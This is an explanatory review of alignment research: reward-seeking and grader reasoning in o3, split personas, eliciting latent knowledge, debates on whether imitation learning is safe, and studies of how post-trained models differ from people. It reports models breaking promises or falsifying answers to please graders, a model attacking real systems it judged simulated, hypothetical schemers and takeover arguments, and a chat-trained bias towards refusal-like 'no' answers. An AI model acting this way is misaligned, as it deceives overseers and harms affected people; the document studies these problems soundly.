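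However, o3 did not always behave differently when it reasoned more about graders. In a test that tempted it to falsify its answers to a safety survey, it reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of the "bad boy" persona from the emergent misalignment experiments. Reasoning about graders was rare in actual use, and they confirmed it in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. nostalgebraist would expect it to be rare, although a model may also think about its grader without writing it down.

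### Different characters for different tasks

Betley's *RL creates split personas* offers a third explanation, that reinforcement learning may teach a model to adopt whichever persona, beliefs included, is most likely to earn reward in a given context. Betley's main example is Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test. The model noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its connections, which were genuine.

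If a model can earn reward in training by attacking what looks like the real internet, and is never penalised for it, training would favour the belief that everything is a simulation, but only on tasks where that belief helps the model earn reward. Betley expects that such a model could judge correctly whether an environment was real if asked, and still call the same environment a simulation when it had a task to finish there.

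Betley thinks this explains hidden triggers better than a constant wish to please a grader would. Suppose training rewards one-word answers whenever a prompt contains "banana". The model will learn to give them, but it seems unlikely to represent a grader who prefers one-word answers to those prompts. The fish recipes are a similar case, and they involved no grader.

Betley concedes that split personas don't explain why models talk more about graders as reinforcement learning continues. He suggests, with about 30% confidence, that models use "the grader would want this" as a convenient excuse. A well-behaved model would hardly ever announce that it was about to misbehave, so training is more likely to reward a justification. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 72% of cheating attempts came with an explicit rationale. However, a reply to Betley's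 post reports that reasoning about graders is associated with higher reward even when there is no misconduct to excuse, which suggests that the reasoning is useful in itself.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

A model can take the same action out of habit or to get reward, so researchers can't tell which from the action alone. They need to check whether the action changes when the model comes to believe that its grader wants something else. A model acting out of habit should keep doing the same thing, while one seeking reward should switch.

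Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made this observation on versions of o3 saved during the same capability training. They used synthetic document training to give two copies of each version opposite beliefs. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders value honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred and never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. For any behaviour f, the measure is

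gap = R(grader wants f, leaders don't) − R(leaders want f, grader doesn't),

where R is how often the model does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The comparison needs both users and graders because of a problem in early trials. If a model learns only that graders like a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please users. Giving users and graders conflicting preferences removes that explanation. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted to see.

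In one test, o3 had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one on trivial choices of coding style, averaged over 14 tests. Its choices between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little.

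Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of GPT-OSS 120B, each of which they had trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version that others had trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

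These results are strong evidence that o3's capability training produced more than fixed habits. They don't show that released models seek reward everywhere, because the o3 versions had received no safety training and the tests were mostly about code. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on only some kinds of task. As a side effect, the documents for both beliefs made the early version break its promise much less often, probably because reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient.

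Researchers could test nostalgebraist's claim by using the same method on both ordinary conversations and tasks that look like exams. A large gap in both would point to a general pursuit of reward, while a large gap only in the exam-like tasks would support the idea of graded episodes. They could study a fault like overselling by convincing one copy of a model that graders now penalise that fault. If that copy oversold its work as often as before, the fault would be a habit. Betley's account predicts that cues in the task itself will matter most, so a model would change its conduct when a request looked more like its training, even if its beliefs about the grader stayed the same.

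## Whether imitating humans is a safe aim

Training a model to imitate people corrects only those differences from human behaviour that a judge can detect, whether the judge is a person, a program or a loss calculated on human text. The model could therefore satisfy the judge and still behave quite differently from people where the judge cannot check. This weakens the reason imitation seems safer than training a model to earn reward, which is that very few people would do anything catastrophic.

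### Two systems that pass the same test

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows an old picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering, so the problem is how to train it to tell people what it knows.

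The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Suppose there are 1,000 such cases, with the diamond safe in 900 and the video plainly showing a thief taking it in the other 100. At least two kinds of reporter would get every case right and so have identical losses. A "direct translator" translates the model's internal information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the AI fools the camera, in which case the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there.

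If people had labelled 10 of the 1,000 videos wrongly, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator. More careful labelling would remove this advantage, but the two would then match the labels equally well. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would produce the translator, since the model has already inferred what is happening, but they saw nothing that would ensure this.

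Training rewards flattery because raters like it, and misleading answers because raters miss the faults. The human simulator can be a problem even when the judges make no mistakes during training, if there is something they can't see later.

*ELK prize results*, from the three researchers' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, describes one idea for breaking the tie. Developers would construct pairs of worlds in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers change. But a reporter might earn the reward by changing its answer in response to some irrelevant difference between the two worlds, without reporting the theft.

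Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather, and its developers have measurements of temperature, rain and wind but not of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, meaning one that reports its own beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct. The strategy may instead produce an agent that simulates the evaluation. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, so training might still usually produce honest agents. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

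### The argument that imitation is probably safe

The human simulator is dangerous because people rely on its answers while something else does the harm. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider whether an imitator would do catastrophic harm itself. They have in mind a very advanced system that learns only by supervised training on human actions. Their argument runs as follows:

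1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If people did gain it, very few of them would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

An advanced imitation learner would probably not cause extinction. Cohen and Hutter add that training pushes such a system towards a safe target, and that anyone who predicts disaster should carefully justify each step of their argument.

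Much depends on what "well" means in the fourth premise. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.001 to actions that no human would take. This adds only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, to its loss on each action, so training does very little to discourage them. Even if the model's probabilities for all actions are within one percentage point of a person's, the model could still do something 1% of the time that the person would do once in a billion times. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) addresses this problem with a theory of imitation designed to keep unlikely events unlikely, including the first finite error bounds for an agent acting in general environments.

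Conquering the world would take a long series of well-chosen actions, which a few random errors wouldn't produce. A critic of imitation therefore has to explain why an imitator's errors would all favour that outcome.

### Imitators that learn to plan

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that people's decisions come partly from planning, so a model that imitates them well should learn something close to their planning process. It probably won't learn exactly the right process. For example, a person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the model might learn to plan without that limit. A planner without the limit has reason to acquire power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal.

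Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters, and noted that small mistakes in copying a person may be harmless and that developers could deliberately choose models that are bad at planning.

Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of this objection, in which a model learns to achieve a goal in the best possible way because that is a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. They reply that the model has to account for all its training data, and that a rule where people act in ordinary human ways in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be oddly complicated. They add that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to guarantee success, so the data contradict the idea that people plan perfectly in that sense.

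This is a good reply when the difference would show during training. A planner that cared as much about the year 10,000 as about next week would spend its money very differently from a person, and training would correct it. Krueger's worry is stronger when nothing in training would reveal the difference. The key collector described earlier looked sensible as long as boxes outnumbered keys. Similarly, an imitator might plan further ahead than people do but behave normally until it has an opportunity that none of the people in its data had.

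### When the imitator cannot do what the person did

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano questions the fourth premise for a different reason. He argues that machines and people are good at different things, so a real system usually can't match a person exactly, and its closest match may be a bad one. He agrees that a perfect copycat would be attractive, because it "never does anything you wouldn't do".

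His example is a person who stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot knocks them over in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that it and the person do the same thing is 0.05q, which is highest when the robot always knocks them over.

The log loss used to train language models leads to the same result. The robot's inability to stack quickly adds the same amount to the loss whatever else it does, and stacking slowly doesn't reduce the loss, because the person never did it. The person's failures add −0.05 ln q, where q is the probability that the robot fails. This term is about 0.15 nats if the robot fails 5% of the time and zero if it always fails. The loss is therefore lowest when the robot always fails, although the developers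 would want it to stack the blocks slowly every time.

Cohen and Hutter's reply to Christiano addresses a different argument, about whether a predictor might come to model its data as the product of outside intelligences. The blocks example is still a problem for their fourth premise, although it threatens the robot's usefulness more than anyone's safety, since humans knock over blocks too. The larger difficulty is that once exact imitation is impossible, safety depends on how the system approximates it. Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduced the intended behaviour, but this brings back the problem of the rater's limits.

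### Predicting people takes more than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text is harder than writing it. Somebody who writes "7,387 = 83 × 89" can choose the two primes and multiply them, but a model predicting what follows the equals sign has to find the factors. He also imagines an actress who correctly predicts the mistakes her character would make and reproduces them on stage, which doesn't mean she is as error-prone as the character. Because predicting human text is different from being human, and harder, he would be surprised if models did it by thinking as people do.

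Several readers objected that this describes the training task but doesn't establish what a model trained on it becomes. Even if they are right, the loss keeps rewarding better prediction after a model reaches human ability, so the fact that humans wrote the data doesn't by itself limit what the model can learn.

A model could therefore produce perfectly human text using abilities that no human has. This possibility alone doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter's argument, which is about what the model does. The danger would have to come from something inside the model using those abilities for its own purposes. Cohen and Hutter answer two arguments of this kind, which they attribute to Yudkowsky.

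The first argument is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that the part of the model making these choices could best achieve its goal, accurate prediction, by seizing the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would first have to believe that its choices affect the world. So far, the only visible effect of those choices has been on the calculation in progress. The much simpler belief that they affect nothing outside the calculation fits this evidence equally well.

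The second argument is that a model that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which will discover that controlling people would serve its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and that simulating it doesn't require ruthless planning. Producing a plan also doesn't mean carrying it out. The planner can work out which emails somebody would send to get computers manufactured without sending them.

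They also consider a model that imitates people during training only to protect some other goal, which it pursues after release. They argue that the scheming part of such a model would do nothing in training except approve the imitating part's work. That job requires no thought, so training would tend to replace the schemer with something simpler or more useful. This argument is most convincing if the two parts are separate. It is less clear what training would do if the same machinery served both purposes.

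These replies apply to a model that only predicts fixed text. If developers turn the model into an agent, its emails are actually sent. If they train it with reinforcement learning, its choices change its surroundings and it is rewarded for the results, which encourages it to learn that its choices matter. Hacker-Opus, which attacked another organisation's systems in a simulation to get a good score, had been trained this way. It is therefore not a counterexample to Cohen and Hutter's argument, which also doesn't cover most current assistants.

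### People with unusual power

The second premise is hard to test because nobody has ever had total control over humanity. "Very few" also allows for some. Suppose one person in 10,000 would let humanity die out if they had the power. A million copies of a model, each imitating a different person, would include about 100 imitations of such people, but also 999,900 others that might stop them. If all the copies imitated the same person, they would very probably all be harmless, but if the developers had picked the wrong person, no copy would try to stop the others.

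The conclusion also covers only extinction. Rulers with much less than total control have enslaved and killed people in large numbers, and a faithful imitation of one of them could do the same. Choosing a decent person to imitate does not remove all the risk. Decent people sometimes behave badly under extreme pressure or when nobody can hold them to account, and no one has shown how they would behave as thousands of copies working at a computer's speed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) credits imitation with many safety benefits, but these depend on the model producing only what safe humans would produce, so somebody has to select those humans and the situations they are in.

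### Why developers went beyond imitation

Steven Byrnes, who proposed that each training signal produces its own kind of misbehaviour, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that imitation is comparatively safe. A model in pretraining copies people without needing a motive to do so, and it tends to pick up the habits and desires behind their behaviour too. People who are kind in ordinary text are seldom preparing to betray someone, so a model that learnt kindness from them probably isn't either.

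Byrnes divides a model's possible behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as rudeness or incoherence. Suppose these make up 60%, 3% and 37% of a pretrained model's behaviour. RLHF removes most of the third kind but doesn't separate the first two, so it leaves about 95% and 5%, still in the ratio of 20 to 1. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then selects whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects this to increase the share of the second kind.

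He thought in 2025 that this had not yet gone very far, because models still owed nearly all their ability to imitation. In his invented example, the chance that a model proves a difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after reinforcement learning with checkers. If we count each doubling of the chance as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. But a user who wants the proof may care far more about the rise from 1% to 30%. A reader of Byrnes's later work pointed out that reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training.

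Developers have a strong reason to keep adding it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. A model might get somewhat further by predicting people who don't exist yet, such as the scientists of a future decade, but it still wouldn't exceed what some conceivable human could do.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that demand for AI that can invent new sciences and industries will push developers towards systems that search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He thinks the protection that came from imitation would fade whether developers modified language models or replaced them, and that nobody yet knows what could take its place.

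One reader replied that people invent things too, and that their social instincts usually keep them from being ruthless about it, so a good enough imitation of people should be able to do the same. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate someone who has studied a branch of mathematics for a month, but not how that person learnt it, at least not in a way that carries over to a completely new subject. If Byrnes is right, the limit comes from how well current models imitate people, not from imitation as an aim. Better imitation of human learning might then extend a model's abilities without making it less safe, although Byrnes doubts this is possible.

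### Imitating how people generalise

Another way to get more from imitation is to change what the model imitates. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the proposal with the huskies photographed on snow, has a model imitate two human judgements. One is how plausible a set of written instructions z is. The other is how likely a label y is for a photograph x if those instructions are correct. A search then looks for the instructions that maximise

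log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P_H is the probability that people would assign and the sum runs over the labelled photographs.

Suppose people judge "a husky looks like a wolf" more plausible than "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" by 15 nats. If both fit the labels equally well, the first keeps its lead however many photographs there are. But if the second fits better by 0.2 nats per photograph, it scores higher overall after 75 photographs. Human judgement can therefore decide between explanations that fit the data equally well, as the husky example requires, but a consistent flaw in the data can outweigh it.

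People label some of the new photographs before a model labels the rest, so no model has to answer a kind of question it hasn't been trained on. The generalisation from old photographs to new ones therefore follows human ideas about what a husky is, rather than whatever the network would have done by itself.

The method needs a model good enough to learn both judgements. People can supply the training data by comparing pairs of instructions or labels, which is easier than estimating probabilities. The method also needs instructions that can express what the model knows. Where words are inadequate, the instructions under the proposal could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A blind person couldn't label photographs from a description of every pixel, but could with the help of parts marked "floppy ears" or "fluffy coat". The notes might be wrong. For example, a part that detects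 snow would fit the training photographs just as well if its note said "husky". People could reject that note if they saw that ears, tail and fur made no difference to the result.

This repair still depends on people's limited ability to judge the instructions. The search favours instructions that people find plausible, so it could select some that are persuasive but false. The risk grows as the instructions get longer, and instructions containing everything a powerful model knows would be far too long for anyone to read. The proposal is to have other AI systems find and explain the relevant parts, but it acknowledges that those systems would already need to be aligned.

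### How human-like safe motives need to be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that safety requires such a close match to people. In an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives models many strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training. In their view, a superintelligent AI would reshape the world to satisfy those drives, and the result would be worthless to people.

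Carlsmith accepts that current methods can't produce an AI that anyone should trust to run the universe without correction. But even an AI with perfect values might seize power to act on them, so he thinks developers should aim instead for AI that follows instructions and refuses to go "rogue" (by resisting shutdown, for example). That depends mostly on how the AI judges its own actions. Somebody with a firm rule against lying, for instance, won't lie now even to prevent five lies later.

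He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that agrees with honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI isn't necessarily dangerous, because the two concepts may also agree in the cases that matter. Two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still be trustworthy in ordinary life. Image classifiers can recognise cats reliably enough to be useful, even though they make mistakes no person would make on pictures designed to fool them.

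The comparison is less reassuring if the AI is looking for loopholes. Suppose honesty and schmonesty disagree about one plan in 1,000. An AI that comes up with a single plan and checks it has a 0.1% chance of picking one they disagree about. If it searches through 10,000 plans for the most profitable one that schmonesty allows, the concepts will disagree about roughly ten of them, and dishonest plans may well be among the most profitable. Carlsmith calls this danger the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that strongly wants some long-term result may find a harmful route that its rules don't quite forbid. He also worries that a rule may carry too little weight when the stakes are high, or may stop applying properly when the AI starts to understand the world in new terms.

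An AI with thoroughly human ideas of honesty could have all of these problems, so human-likeness isn't enough to make an AI safe. Carlsmith thinks its main benefit is that people can better predict what a human-like AI will do in a new situation. When an AI is less human-like, he thinks researchers can regain some of that predictability by training models on one range of choices and testing them on another, provided the models aren't deliberately misleading the researchers. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that strange motives could be safe enough, but he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than people.

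## How closely trained models match human behaviour

Carlsmith's hope that people can predict a human-like AI depends on how closely the AI resembles people. A model might write in a human style and describe its reasoning in human terms, yet make different choices from people. Researchers have measured writing style, descriptions of reasoning and choices separately. Post-training makes models more like people in some respects and less like them in others.

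### Predicting what people choose

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, reported in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants pressed E for real English words such as "seaplane" and R for invented ones such as "bunkpunk". A language model reads the instructions and the session so far, then assigns a probability to the participant's next response. The researchers scored these predictions with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, so a lower average loss means the model predicts people better.

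Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. To show how much better, the researchers calculated Cohen's d for each experiment and averaged the results:

d = (mean loss of the post-trained model − mean loss of the base model) / s,

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the individual losses vary. If the mean losses were 1.57 and 1.50 and s were 0.5, d would be 0.14. Assuming the losses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model would then be higher than a randomly chosen one from the base model 54% of the time. With no difference between the models, it would be higher 50% of the time.

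The average d was 0.14 for reasoning models, 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.07 for models extended to process images. Psychologists usually count even 0.2 as a small effect, so these differences would be unnoticeable in a single conversation, but they nearly always went in the same direction. Putting the experiments into the chat format that the post-trained models normally use made their predictions worse, so an unsuitable prompt didn't cause the differences.

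The gap grew with each generation of Qwen models tuned to follow instructions. The average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. This trend comes from one model family, and the study tested only models with openly published weights, so the results don't show how large the gap is for Claude or ChatGPT.

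### Why post-trained models predict people less well

Overconfidence may be one reason that post-trained models predict people's responses less well than base models, since RLHF reduces the variety of a model's answers. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B. A model that predicts exactly these shares has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives A a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.93, although both correctly predict that A is the more popular choice. Overconfidence alone would not make a model worse at picking people's most likely responses, but Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were less accurate than base models at this too.

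The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well in the language experiments because they are models of human language, and that post-training moves them away from that. In reasoning experiments, people often make mistakes because they rely on rules of thumb. Someone who has just seen a coin land heads five times may bet on tails because it seems due. A base model may predict that bet, while reasoning training rewards the correct answer, that tails is no more likely than before. Developers want this part of the gap, because a model that stops making the mistake is more useful to people even though it behaves less like them.

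Training on different data can also bring a model's behaviour closer to people's. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about ten million responses from 160 psychology experiments. On tasks that weren't in its training data, it predicted people's behaviour better than it did before fine-tuning, with an average effect size (d) of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true average could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.5. Even with that uncertainty, the result is evidence that fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a model less human-like. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, whereas ordinary post-training rewards answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks.

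### Changing one word

A model may match people on familiar questions but not respond as they would when those questions change. Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how ethical the actions in 464 short scenarios were. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, later suspected that the match depended on the scenarios resembling text the model had already seen. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words in each, sometimes only one letter.

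The researchers collected ratings from 374 people in the United States, each of whom saw either the original scenarios or the reworded ones. They gave four language models the same instructions, including a warning that odd-looking words were not errors. The table shows average ratings for some of the scenarios, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Original action, then reworded action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
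|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, then rightfully convicted ones | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win, then running in it to win | −2.51, then 1.22 | −3.80, then −3.90 |
| Setting traps for stray cats, then for rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

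On the original scenarios, the correlation between each model's ratings and people's was at least 0.97. On the reworded ones, it fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points per scenario, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42 and GPT-3.5's by 0.75. Centaur, which was built by training Llama 3.1 on ten million human responses, changed its ratings by 1.25 points, hardly more than Llama 3.1's 1.18. The additional training had not noticeably helped it with these scenarios.

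Some of the new sentences are very strange, such as one about closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", and people disagreed widely about how to rate many of the new sentences. A model might also have treated "shave" as a misprint of "shame", despite the warning. But that can't explain why GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the lowest possible rating to running in a marathon to win, an ordinary thing to do. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two GPT models. One of the study's tests found no reliable difference between their response to the rewording and people's, although a second test did. All four models are now old, and newer ones may be more sensitive to the changes.

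Models can also fail in the opposite way, by changing their answer when the meaning stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices between two moral options could depend on whether the prompt labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements, based on questions in a single format, could not be upheld. In both kinds of failure, as in OLMo 2's reliance on sentence patterns, the answer depends on a feature of the text that a person would ignore.

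### A preference for "no"

Post-training may also give models biases that people lack. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers to realistic dilemmas with those of four chat models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The chat models tended to answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

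Answering "no" both to leaving and to staying is contradictory, because someone who wouldn't leave must stay. If a model answered "yes" to leaving 20% of the time, it should answer "yes" to staying 80% of the time. If it answered "yes" to staying only 50% of the time, the 30-point shortfall would measure its bias towards the word "no", regardless of which choice "no" implied.

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study with four experiments. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good to the models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They were also more altruistic, for instance about donating money or saving water in a drought. The second experiment, with 474 new participants,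 used different wordings of logically equivalent questions. The models again favoured inaction, and also favoured answering "no", while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The same biases appeared in the third experiment, which used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

In the last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur did not. This is good evidence that chat training caused the biases in Llama, but it doesn't show which part of that training was responsible, and the experiment covered only one family of models. A possible cause is that cautious answers look responsible to the people who write or rate them. A rater who sees only one version of the roommate question can't tell that the model would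 contradict itself on the other. In Dolan's article, Maier similarly argues that rating individual answers isn't enough to detect such inconsistencies.

Post-training can therefore make models less like people in two ways. It removes some human mistakes, such as betting on tails because it seems due, and it adds mistakes that people rarely make. Psych-201 scores both changes as a worse match with human behaviour, although only the first is an improvement.

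### Groups and individuals

Companies and researchers increasingly use models to stand in for people, which requires the models to match either a group or a particular person. Models can match groups quite well. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 people who had answered surveys about new personal-care products. The simulation reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys. But the surveys measured how willing people said they were to buy a product, so the study doesn't show that the simulation could predict actual purchases.

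Particular people are much harder to simulate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study from Columbia Business School, tested "digital twins", models that receive information about a real person and are asked to answer questions as that person would. Gupta (2026) covers the study in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, and InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives its main figures. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including personality tests and financial decisions. The people and their twins then answered 164 new questions on subjects such as fake news and job applications.

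The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.746 when it received only 14 basic facts about each person, such as age and income, and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins therefore beat random answers by 0.119 points, of which 0.105 came from what the model had learned about people in general, 0.012 from the basic facts and only 0.002 from the remaining personal information.

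A model can score high accuracy without capturing how individuals differ. If 75 people in 100 would share a news story, a model that predicts "share" for everyone is right 75% of the time but doesn't distinguish between them. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is a better test. It was 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the model with only the basic facts, so the extra information helped somewhat, but the correlation was still weak. Olivier Toubia, a professor who spoke about the results, compared it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

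The twins' errors were also systematic. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. They behaved more rationally than the people they represented, were more inclined to say that others can be trusted, and underestimated how much time those people spent on TikTok and Netflix. A survey that replaced people with twins would therefore misrepresent some groups more than others and make people look more rational than they are.

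Binz and colleagues found even less benefit from personal details. Before each transcript, they added a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, plus any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results they had. The effect on predictions ranged from slightly harmful (d = −0.02) to slightly helpful (d = 0.02). It was no larger in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age ought to help, perhaps partly because the transcript already contained the participant's earlier responses. If a transcript already shows fifty cautious bets, adding that the participant is 62 may do little to improve predictions.

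Details about a person can help more when they concern the subject of the question. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes a test of this by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. They interviewed 54 people about subjects such as public health care, surveillance and housing, then asked models to predict how each person would answer in new situations. Giving GPT-4o each person's own interview raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 63.1%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 68.6%, compared with the 85.7% of answers that stayed the same when the people themselves answered again two weeks later.

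The models were better at working out what people currently believed, with a best score of 77.6%, than at predicting their answers in new situations. Longer interviews didn't reliably improve those predictions, and one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the interviews got longer. On the health care questions, GPT-4o was right only 49.4% of the time about whether somebody's view would change, but when it predicted a change, it chose the right direction 88.9% of the time. Somebody can say in an interview that they support public health care without saying how large a tax rise would make them oppose it.

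### Human style and human conduct

Even the most noticeable human qualities of a chatbot's writing do not fully match those of human text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of news articles, college essays, short stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, at about the same length as the originals. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

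These figures may exaggerate how human the base models' writing was. If the detectors learned mostly from chatbot text, they would miss text that doesn't sound like a chatbot. Anand and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on detectors. Starting from each word, they found the longest run of words that also appeared in a huge collection of mostly human text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of writing, human text had the longest runs, followed by text from base models and then post-trained models, so post-training had moved the models away from phrases that people commonly write.

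Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They measured how human a text's tone is with the score

T(s) = log [P("he said" or "she said", then s) / P("it said", then s)],

where s is the text and GPT-2, an early language model, supplies the probabilities. "Hello!" gets a positive score because a person is more likely than a thing to say it, while computer code gets a negative one. Chatbots' answers scored lower than people's answers to the same prompts but higher than ordinary web text. Cheng and colleagues therefore attribute the human-like tone to post-training and not to the web text used in pretraining.

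The two studies measure different things, so post-training can make a model sound more like a person speaking while making its text less like typical human writing. An encyclopedia entry, for example, is typical human writing but doesn't sound like one person talking to another. A chatbot that opens with "Happy to help!" sounds more like somebody speaking, even if the rest of its answer is unlike what a person would write.

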